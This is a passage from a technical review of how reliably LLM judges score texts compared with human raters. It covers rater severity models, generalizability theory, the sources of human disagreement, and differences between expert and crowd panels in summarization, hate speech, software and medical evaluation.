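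A correction for a judge's severity can also stop working when the model is updated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. All five version changes in the audit shifted the scores by more than chance would explain. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected agreement statistics to miss such shifts. Correcting for severity did not reliably change which judges agreed best with people, which Sunkavalli had also predicted it would. Severity therefore matters a great deal for pass marks and averages, but the audit found no clear sign that it distorts the choice between judges.

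### The many-facet Rasch model

Raw averages become misleading when raters score different texts, because a low average may mean a harsh rater or a poor set of texts. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two. It describes the choice between a score of k and the next lower score:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

- θₙ is the quality of text n.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of criterion i, which is high if even good texts seldom score well on it.
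- αⱼ is the severity of rater j.
- τₖ is the threshold for category k, meaning how much harder or easier the step up to that score is than the other steps.

All four terms are in logits, the units of log-odds. Suppose k is 4, θ is 2, δ is 0.5, α is 0.5 and τ is 1. The right side is then 0, so scores of 3 and 4 are equally likely. If the rater were one logit more severe, the odds of a 4 against a 3 would fall to 0.37 to 1. When that rater gave one of these two scores, it would be a 3 about 73% of the time.

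Because the model only adds its terms, it assumes that a severe rater is equally severe on every text and criterion. It also has no separate loading for each rater, so a judge that halves every difference, as in the example above, will not fit it. Rasch practitioners treat such a misfit as a finding about the rater or the criteria rather than as a reason to change the model.

Differential rater functioning occurs when a rater is not equally severe across groups or conditions. To test for it, one subtracts a further term, βⱼₘ, for rater j and group or condition m. If βⱼₘ is reliably above zero, the rater is harsher on that group than the quality of the texts and the rater's general severity would predict. Similarly, differential item functioning occurs when a criterion is harder for one group than for another of the same overall level.

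### Hate speech: good agreement, different thresholds

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, one of the datasets on which no judge passed Omar and colleagues' test. In the corpus, 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Here θ is how hateful the comment is, so a severe rater is less likely than others to mark a comment as hateful.

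Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the severity of nine LLMs on 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations, holding the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from people. The LLMs did well by the usual measures, and their weighted kappa with the median human answer averaged between 0.70 and 0.92, depending on the question. Yet all nine marked comments as hateful more readily than the median person. Severity was −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (r = 0.52).

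These overall figures hide opposite errors on individual questions. Compared with people, the LLMs were especially likely to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to judge that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. For example, one comment described violent actions against disabled people. About 88% of each group found it violent, but 75% of the people and only one of the nine LLMs found it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the LLMs interpret the most serious questions more literally. If so, a judge's total over the ten questions could match people's even though several of its answers differ.

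To test for differential rater functioning, the researchers first reversed the order of the questions. Most LLMs became more severe, though the change was significant only for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. The researchers then compared 14 target groups on 5,990 comments, and 82 of the 126 combinations of LLM and group showed a significant difference. All nine LLMs were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted, and most were less likely to flag comments about gay people. With so many ratings, even small differences can be statistically significant. Because the scale is based on people's ratings, the results show that LLMs and people treat the groups differently, but not which of them is biased.

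The LLMs' thresholds were also out of order on the dehumanization, violence and genocide questions, where choosing "strongly agree" should take a more hateful comment than choosing "agree". This can happen when raters rarely use the middle of a scale, so that its five answers work more like two. Agreement among the LLMs did not reveal this problem, as alpha was 0.76 on the violence question. People's ratings had a similar problem on the genocide question, which the corpus's creators had already reduced to two categories.

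### A different scale or a different quality?

The Rasch model can't represent differences in how sharply raters separate good texts from poor ones. The graded response model can:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The discrimination parameter, a, corresponds to the loading, and bₖ is the quality at which a score of k or higher has a 50% chance. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted this model to seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which are now old. They first made trivial changes to each prompt, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. No judge met their consistency thresholds on every criterion.

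On the coherence of summaries, every judge's estimate of quality rose steadily with the human score, but at different rates, which suggests that the judges were measuring the same quality on different scales. On the visual quality of edited images, some estimates levelled off or fell as the human score rose. Rescaling can't correct this, so the judges were probably responding to different aspects of the images. Correlations between individual scores were between 0.2 and 0.5 on the text tasks and close to zero on the image tasks, which fits this interpretation.

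People and judges may broadly agree about quality but find different cases hard. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of the SummEval summaries and another to the ratings of 17 open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. For each summary and criterion, they measured how far the ratings were, on average, from each Rasch model's predictions. A large gap means that the raters disagreed or departed from their usual patterns.

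The quality estimates of people and judges correlated at 0.37, but their gaps correlated at only 0.15. Weak judges don't fully explain this difference, because with only the three expert raters and the judges of at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was 0.09 for the gaps. Noise probably lowers the gap correlations, since each human gap comes from only a few people.

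But noise can't easily explain the differences between criteria. On consistency with the source article, 75% of the judges' gaps were above the median for all their ratings, compared with 51% of people's. On coherence, the figures were 35% for the judges and 57% for people. Judging consistency requires checking claims against the article, which may be hard for small models, while coherence may leave people more room to apply their own standards.

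### How far a score generalizes

A judge's score also depends on the particular model, prompt and run that produced it. Generalizability theory measures how much each source contributes to the variance in scores, and then predicts how reliable an average over several raters or tasks would be. For ranking students, the coefficient is:

G = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₚₜ/nₜ + σ²ₚᵣ/nᵣ + σ²ₚₜᵣ/(nₜnᵣ))

Here σ²ₚ is the variance between students. The other terms measure how much the students' order changes with the task (t), the rater (r) or their combination, and n is the number of tasks or raters in the average.

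*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied this to 30 students who each wrote two stories and two emails in Chinese. Two trained people and seven LLMs scored the texts. For two stories and two human raters, the coefficient is 0.286 / (0.286 + 0.093/2 + 0.059/2 + 0.068/4), or about 0.75. For two LLM raters, it is 0.65, mainly because the last term is more than four times as large, meaning that the LLMs disagreed more about which student did better on which story. The gap is wider on the emails, with 0.72 for people and 0.51 for LLMs. The LLMs ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the numbers are out of date, but the method also applies to newer models.

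For example, it can show whether to run one judge several times or use several judges. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, real differences between essays made up about 60% of the variance, disagreement between judges about particular essays and topics 15%, and variation between runs 8%. The remaining 17% came from differences in overall severity, which don't affect a ranking. These shares give a coefficient of 0.72 for one judge run once. With three calls, the coefficient is 0.77 for one judge run three times and 0.89 for three judges run once each.

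A high coefficient does not show that the judges agree with people. If all the judges reward length, the extra points for long texts count as real differences between texts. Kishore (2026) simulates ratings with this bias in the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*. Neither the coefficient nor the usual agreement statistics detect the bias. It appears only in a test of whether the gap between LLM and human scores grows with length.

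### What reliability without a human reference measures

Some older statistics, from classical test theory, require neither human labels nor a second judge. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the yes-or-no items on a test rank the people who take it. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated KR-20 for the marks Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to 180 short science answers, using checklists of ten points. The correct marks were known because Zhu had constructed the answers.

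KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, so the 0.52 reflects the answers and checklists rather than the judge's reliability. The match was partly luck, because the judge's errors were clustered, which tends to raise KR-20. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good to 0.68 when they varied widely.

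The statistic can't isolate the judge because a single judge with a single prompt provides no variation between raters. Isolating it requires varying the judge or the prompt, or comparing the marks with correct labels. Here, comparison with the labels showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Zhu raises a related objection to Choi and colleagues, who treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Choi and colleagues' coefficient also depends on how much the rated samples differ in quality, so the same judge could score above 0.7 on a varied set and below it on a uniform one.

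### Do models built for people fit LLMs?

Sühr and colleagues argue that tests calibrated on people don't transfer to LLMs without fresh validation. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the arm has no heartbeat. They mainly target intelligence and personality tests in which the LLM is the test-taker and may lack the trait being measured. That part of the objection applies less to LLM judges, because they rate texts that people can rate too. But the measurement models also rely on assumptions about how raters behave, which may hold for people but not for LLMs.

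The evidence on these assumptions is mixed. Cong and colleagues checked the overall fit of their two Rasch models and found that the standardized prediction errors had a standard deviation of 1.02 for people and 1.03 for the LLMs, close to the expected value of about 1. Leaving out raters who fitted poorly did not change the main results. However, the assumption that higher categories have higher thresholds failed for the LLMs on the most serious hate-speech questions, as described above.

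The Rasch model also assumes that a rater's scores on different criteria are unrelated once it has accounted for quality, severity and difficulty. This assumption failed badly in the essay audit, where each judge scored all five criteria in one response. The scores varied around the model's predictions only 0.11 to 0.78 times as much as expected. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only as a description and checked the findings about severity against raw averages, which put the judges in the same order. In a follow-up with six of the cheaper judges, scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the excess correlation between criteria.

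Finally, in the models, each rater's severity is fixed. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese scoring instructions, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau = 0.89), but rewording the English instructions changed the order considerably (0.56). For the English essays, severity therefore depended on the prompt as well as the judge, so a correction estimated with one prompt may be wrong for another.

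## Does disagreement among people predict disagreement with the judge?

LLM judges usually agree less with people on the tasks and texts where people agree less with one another. This is partly because even a perfect judge can't match ratings that contradict each other. How to interpret the judge's lower agreement depends on why people disagree.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, and it answers "seven minutes". Seven of ten raters call the answer helpful. The other three may have made a careless error, such as clicking the wrong button. They may be unsure whether seven minutes is right, because the question doesn't say whether the egg should be soft or hard. Or they may read the question and the answer as the others do, but want an explanation along with the number.

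Careless errors are random, so they mostly cancel out when enough people rate the same item. An LLM judge is unlikely to reproduce these errors, so it may agree only moderately with careless raters and still be more accurate than any of them.

When an item is ambiguous, adding raters gives a more precise estimate of how opinion splits but doesn't show which reading is right. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) distinguishes ambiguity in the narrow sense, where the context doesn't reveal what the speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" lacks a clear definition. More context can fix the first problem, and a better rubric can fix the second. Until then, when a judge departs from the majority, its verdict may reflect another defensible reading.

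When raters disagree because their preferences differ, a clearer rubric helps only by telling them whose preference to apply. A rule that helpful answers must give reasons might make all ten raters agree, but their ratings would no longer show what each of them finds helpful. A judge that gives one verdict will disagree with some raters however good it is, so its user has to decide whose preferences it should follow.

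One rating per person isn't enough to tell the three causes of disagreement apart. Careless raters contradict themselves when they see the same item again, ambiguity shrinks when the instructions improve, and stable preferences show up as a consistent pattern across many items. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* cites several analyses that attribute most disagreement in language tasks to systematic causes such as ambiguity rather than to carelessness.

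### The ceiling on a judge's correlation

Classical test theory splits each rating into two parts:

rating = shared value + error

An item's shared value is the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. Everything else in a rating counts as error, including the rater's sincere and stable preferences. The reliability of a single rating, r₁, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the shared value, and it is also the expected correlation between two raters.

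Averaging over n raters keeps the variance of the shared value and divides the error variance by n. The reliability of the average therefore follows the Spearman–Brown formula:

rₙ = n·r₁ / (1 + (n − 1)·r₁)

If the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, the judge can only correlate with the panel average through the shared value. The standard deviation of the shared value is √rₙ times that of the panel average, so:

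correlation with the panel = correlation with the shared value × √rₙ

The correlation with the shared value can't exceed 1, which makes √rₙ the ceiling. With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, the ceiling rises slowly:

| Raters in the panel | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

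A judge that correlates at 0.60 with the panel of three therefore correlates at 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 with the shared value, compared with 0.55 for a single person. The judge predicts average opinion much better than a typical rater does, even though its correlation with the panel is only 0.60.

This ceiling applies to Pearson correlations, while kappa and alpha have different limits. Reaching it wouldn't show that a judge is valid, since a judge that shares the raters' biases could reach it too. The ceiling also assumes that the judge has no information about individual raters. A judge with information about one person's stable preferences could exceed 0.55 with that person, because those preferences would no longer act as random error.

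The formula implies that judge–human agreement will fall wherever human–human agreement falls, even if the judge is equally good everywhere. A drop in both is therefore weak evidence that people and judges struggle with the same things.

### Fourteen coding tasks in political science

The 14 tasks that Nakamura and colleagues coded show this joint fall clearly. Thirteen LLMs, from the old Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classified the same texts as the three human coders, using the same written instructions, or codebook. The coders' alpha ranged from 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. These are the averages for the more and less reliable halves of the tasks, leaving out Mistral 7B, which did worse:

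| Tasks | Alpha between people | Alpha between LLMs and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ceiling could explain most of that drop, but not why the LLMs also disagreed with one another more often on the texts that divided people. In the more reliable tasks, two randomly drawn models had roughly an 8% chance of giving different labels when the three coders were unanimous and a 25% chance when they split. In the less reliable tasks, the chances were 9% and 24%. If the coders had split mainly through carelessness, the splits would have fallen more or less at random, and the LLMs would have disagreed about equally whether or not the coders did. So something in the texts or the codebooks must have divided both the coders and the LLMs.

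Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts per study. The workers too disagreed more on texts where the coders had split, but they agreed with the coders less than the LLMs did, as one would expect if they were more careless.

To test whether the codebook was at fault, the researchers rewrote it for one task, identifying texts about an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent LLMs reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

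This is good evidence that vague instructions caused much of the original disagreement on that task, but it covers only one task. The coders were also the researchers, who had written the new rules and seen the texts before. The LLMs had no such advantage, though their agreement with the coders would have risen somewhat anyway once the coders' labels became more consistent.

Raising agreement can also reduce validity. A rule that every unclear text counts as a "no" will make coders agree without making the texts clearer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead. If 30 of 100 texts clearly fit a category, 50 clearly don't, and 20 are defensible either way, the share that fits is between 30% and 50%.

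### Do judges beat people on contested items?

In the more reliable political science tasks, the LLMs matched a held-out coder on about 89% of the texts where the other two coders agreed and 66% of those where they disagreed. Results like this can seem to show that judges do better than people where people disagree, because human coders average only 50% on such texts, but selecting the texts this way fixes the human average. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third always agrees with exactly one of them, so even an excellent coder would average 50%.

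He and colleagues showed in November 2026 that such effects can account for apparent judge advantages in software engineering. One of their benchmarks has 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people scored how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the half where their scores differed by at least two points, GPT-4 agreed with the median score at an alpha of 0.63, while the people agreed with one another at 0.40.

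Most of this lead disappears against the matched human baseline. A held-out person agreed with the median of the other five at 0.57, and the remaining difference was not significant. That difference shrank to 0.03 when one group of three raters selected the contested messages and a different group scored them. GPT-4 still agreed with individual people slightly more (by 0.07) than they agreed with one another, but selecting messages on which these same people disagreed could have contributed to this gap.

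On short descriptions of code, GPT-4 Turbo kept its lead over people even with a matched baseline. Three people rated how well each description covered the code's content. Where all three gave different scores, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while held-out people scored about zero. Next, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to decide which descriptions were contested. This person appeared to beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same descriptions, GPT-4 Turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. An ordinary rater could therefore seem to outperform people as much as the LLM did.

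GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are old, but He and colleagues also tested newer models, with no consistent improvement. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how well human disagreement predicts where a recent judge departs from the panel's median:

| Criterion | Alpha between people, all items | Opus, most human agreement | Opus, some disagreement | Opus, most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
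| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Java descriptions: content | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Java descriptions: fluency | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Java descriptions: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Java code: readability | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.02 |

Opus agreed less with the median on the most contested items than on the least contested ones in eight of nine cases, including the three criteria for Python descriptions. The exception, on why the code changed, is probably due more to the scores than to the judge, because most of the unanimous messages have the same score, which lowers alpha.

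Conciseness is a more serious exception, because Opus did badly even where people agreed. He et al. also calculated Human-Ceiling Agreement, which gives little weight to items people disagreed on. It compares the judge with each person's rating, and weights each item by how much closer people's ratings are to one another than random scores would be to them. If all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has none. Random scoring gets 0 and human agreement gets 1. On the conciseness of Java descriptions, Opus got −0.32, so its scores were further from people's than random ones. Disagreement among people can't explain that failure, since 89% of the weight was on descriptions that all three people had scored the same.

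### When several answers are defensible

Ambiguity also causes a problem that agreement statistics can't reveal, because most rating tasks allow only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. It contrasts the usual forced choice with a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

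Suppose raters must label a comment either toxic or harmless, and they split evenly. Each half may think the other is wrong, or everyone may find both answers reasonable and pick one more or less at random. The split is the same in both cases, but half the raters find "toxic" reasonable in the first and all of them do in the second. A website that hides comments when at least 60% of people find "toxic" reasonable should hide this one only in the second case.

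Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can't recover the response sets from forced choices, no matter how many one collects, unless the task has an option for every combination of answers. In a yes/no task, that means adding a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both answers are reasonable.

Validating judges against forced choices can select the wrong one. Imagine 100 comments, of which 40 are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless, and 20 could reasonably be either. When people have to choose, they call the 20 harmless. Judge A rates both answers as reasonable for these 20 but labels them toxic when it has to choose. Judge B rates only "harmless" as reasonable. B agrees with people's forced choices on all 100 comments and A on only 80, so the usual validation selects B. But a moderator who wants to hide anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs A, because B would let all 20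 through.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judges that ranked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, for example, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxic comments by response sets but ranked second worst under forced choice.

The researchers never asked people for response sets, so these results depend on an assumed fixed chance that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this chance over the range they had measured in LLMs, which was wide. On the fluency of summaries, for example, the estimates went from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another. The experiments therefore show how badly forced choice can mislead, but not how often it misleads when the raters are real people.

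The simplest remedy is a well-defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark all reasonable answers. If raters have already made forced choices, collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample can recover much of the missing information. In their experiments, 100 items were enough to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

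### Agreeing on the details but not on the winner

With preference heterogeneity, people may notice the same things about two answers and still prefer different ones. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates comparing two answers on single attributes, such as clarity or detail, from weighing those attributes to pick a winner. Seven people did both for 21 hand-picked pairs of answers on which LLM judges had disagreed. They agreed with one another 92.8% of the time on the attributes, but only 57.6% on which answer was better overall. When seven people split five to two, 52% of the possible pairs of raters agree, and when they split six to one, 71% do, so the typical pair of answers divided the group quite deeply.

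A simple model shows how this can happen:

log-odds of preferring answer A = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is 1 if A has more of an attribute and −1 if B does, each w is the weight a person gives that attribute, and b is a general leaning toward A. Suppose A is clearer, B is more detailed, and b is zero. A person with a weight of 1.5 on clarity and 0.5 on detail has log-odds of 1 of preferring A, which is a 73% chance. A person with the weights reversed has a 27% chance, even though both people agree about which answer is clearer and which is more detailed.

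The evidence for different weights comes from LLMs, since the human study was too small to estimate them for each person. Cao and colleagues had 21 LLM judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers on 87 attributes. The weights that best predicted a judge's choices were very similar in different halves of its data, but those of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. In one case, 19 judges split eight to eleven over two home workout plans, although all of them found the second plan more specific and 18 found the first more insightful. (The remaining judge's verdict on insight changed with the order of the plans.)

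The human result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The raters compared only two or three selected attributes per pair, and they may have agreed so often because those differences were obvious. An overall verdict may also be noisier than a verdict on one attribute. The LLMs also judged some of the attributes that mattered most differently. When two LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate.

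If a judge rates the attributes as people do but weighs them differently, one can keep its attribute verdicts and change the weights. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to the preference labels in each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of these labels came from other AI models or from benchmarks, so the gain isn't purely in agreement with people. Because each dataset gets only one set of weights, this method moves a judge closer to the dataset's typical standard but can't satisfy people in it who want different things.

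### Can a judge learn to predict the spread?

Instead of picking a winner, a judge could estimate how many people would prefer each answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, to state the probability that a random rater prefers answer B. Their most successful method needs only one vote per pair of answers and rewards the model according to the Brier score:

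reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when p equals the true share of raters who prefer B. If 70% of raters prefer B, a judge that always outputs 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, while one that always outputs 1 gets only 0.70.

On new pairs with ten votes each, this training reduced Gemma's mean squared error to 0.076, from 0.107 when the untrained model reasoned before stating a probability. The trained model's typical error is still about 28 percentage points, and noise in the ten votes can explain only part of it. Rescaling the untrained model's internal scores by a single fitted constant takes much less compute and reduced the mean squared error to 0.084.

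The main limitation is that the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people. The results show that a model can learn to predict how another model's answers vary, which may be very different from how people's answers vary. Li and colleagues also tested Gemma on human labels from the PandaLM dataset, and it agreed with 73% of them. But that test only measured whether Gemma picks the preferred answer, so it doesn't show whether Gemma can predict how people's votes split.

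*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* uses human labels for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers, though it mainly tests prompting rather than training. The models were from 2025 or earlier. Asking a model directly what share of people would choose a label worked better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting its answers. On the items that divided people most, asking directly gave the more accurate split in 98% of comparisons. This is probably because a model that is confident about which label is most common will give that label all ten times, even if it is also confident that many people would disagree.

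Adding five labelled examples to the prompt usually improved the predicted split on hate speech but made it worse in every comparison on chatbot answers. Examples may help more where raters share a convention, as with the Loneliness and Persuasion data, and hate speech raters work from a detailed definition.

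## Does the answer depend on which people are asked?

Two groups of people can each agree among themselves and still disagree almost completely with each other, in which case a judge that matches one group will do badly against the other. SummEval can be used to test this because it keeps the ratings of two panels separate. Three experts with a background in summarization research and five crowd workers scored the same 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from 100 articles.

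Narayanan had Qwen2.5 32B, an old open model, score all the summaries too. These are the Pearson correlations with each panel's average, along with two comparisons between people:

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowd worker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
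| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge seems to predict the experts' ratings fairly well but is useless for predicting the crowd's. Random error in the crowd's ratings can't explain the gap, because their average has a reliability of about 0.83, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.91. A weak judge can't explain it either, because the experts' average predicts the crowd's ratings no better than the judge does. When Narayanan compared models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the mean correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

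### What each panel's ratings distinguish

To find out what the ratings respond to, Narayanan calculated eta squared, the share of the variance in scores that a grouping of the items explains:

η² = variation between the group averages / total variation

Suppose two systems write two summaries each. If a rater gives the first system's summaries a 4 and a 5 and the second's a 1 and a 2, η² is 0.9, because most of the variation is between the systems. If each system gets a 5 and a 1, their averages are equal and η² is 0. Random scores give an η² of about (groups − 1) / (items − 1). For SummEval, that is 15/1,599 (0.009) with summaries grouped by system and 99/1,599 (0.062) with summaries grouped by article.

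The share of variance in ratings explained by which system wrote the summary (η²) was 0.18 to 0.34 for the experts, depending on the criterion, and 0.32 to 0.45 for the judge. For the crowd it was 0.006 to 0.012, which is no more than chance would produce. A researcher who ranked the 16 systems by the crowd's ratings would therefore be ranking noise, and couldn't tell this from the ratings' reliability. However, a high η² doesn't prove that ratings are valid. A rater who simply rewarded length would also get one, because some systems write much longer summaries than others.

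It is hard to say what the crowd workers were rating. The article being summarized explains some of the variance in their average ratings (η² = 0.11 to 0.16), but only 5% to 10% after allowing for chance. The workers agreed on far more than that, so most of their agreement must concern individual summaries. Yet what they agreed on is nearly unrelated to the experts' ratings, the system that wrote the summary or the summary's length. This would be strange if the crowd and the experts merely differed in taste, but it would happen if the dataset had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles. There is no direct evidence of such an error. Narayanan's check of the data, which reproduced published alphas, couldn't have detected it, because alpha within a panel is the same whichever summaries the ratings are attached to.

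Even if the data are sound, the two panels differed in more than expertise. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second round, which raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd workers rated once and anonymously. Narayanan also used only one model family and one prompt, and found no other dataset among 13 candidates that would support the same test on individual items.

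Newer models give similar results on the same data. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the judges agreed with the experts' median at alphas of 0.47 to 0.65, while the crowd's median never exceeded 0.06. In a matched comparison with a held-out expert, both judges did better on relevance and worse on coherence and consistency. Fluency was an exception, discussed at the end of this section.

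### Why a small leaderboard hides the difference

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed about half the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too. The experts and the crowd workers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 such comparisons.

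These figures probably overstate the effect of expertise. Suppose 80% of both experts and non-experts prefer answer A. Two random people will both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time. If two such pairs each agree internally, they will pick opposite winners in 11% of cases (2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68²), so a reversal rate of 9.2% could arise without any difference between the two populations. Comparing two pairs of crowd workers would show how much chance contributes, but MultiPref has only one expert pair and one crowd pair per comparison.

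Despite the reversals, both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha shows that this is weak evidence of robustness. Switching from experts to crowd workers moved the models' win rates by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Two neighbours on the leaderboard swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them, and that difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, the gaps would be 2.2 points, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that all nine pairs keep their order would be only 14%, compared with 72% for all pairs among six models and close to zero among twenty.

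The calculation assumes that the models' shifts are independent. Some of the shift would also occur with any new sample of raters. But a developer choosing between two models a point apart has the same problem whatever causes the shift.

Jha also tested three open judges, two from the Qwen3.6 family and one Gemma 4 model. All three agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points, the opposite of the SummEval result. The gap was smaller in Jha's planned main analysis, where it was clearly above zero for only one judge. It could also be partly due to the experts' labels being noisier. Still, these results don't support the idea that LLM judges generally agree more with experts than with crowds.

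### Doctors, lawyers and scientists

In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues found that dietitians agreed with LLM judges 68% of the time and clinical psychologists 64%. *CQA-Eval* (2025) contrasts this with another study, in which experts agreed with GPT-4o on the correctness of 75% of clinical answers. Newer judges sometimes agree with specialists as much as specialists agree with one another, but agreement varies greatly by task.

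*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed medical evidence. It compared three leading models with physicians on five tasks, and counted two scores as agreeing if they differed by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on other scales.

| What the physicians scored | Agreement between physicians | Best LLM judge |
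|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses for published hospital cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions about managing a patient's care | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnoses in an emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The last column overstates how well the judges would do in practice, since one would have to know in advance which model to use for each task. On diagnostic reasoning, Claude and GPT-5 reached only 28% and 30%. Much of this is probably because they graded more harshly than the physicians. On average, they scored the answers 17 and 15 percentage points lower, and the tolerance was 10. A single correction wouldn't fix this, because Claude was also 17 points too harsh on the published hospital cases but 4 points too lenient on the emergency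 cases.

The verdict on a medical judge also depends on which physicians provide the standard:

- In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies with a median agreement of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.
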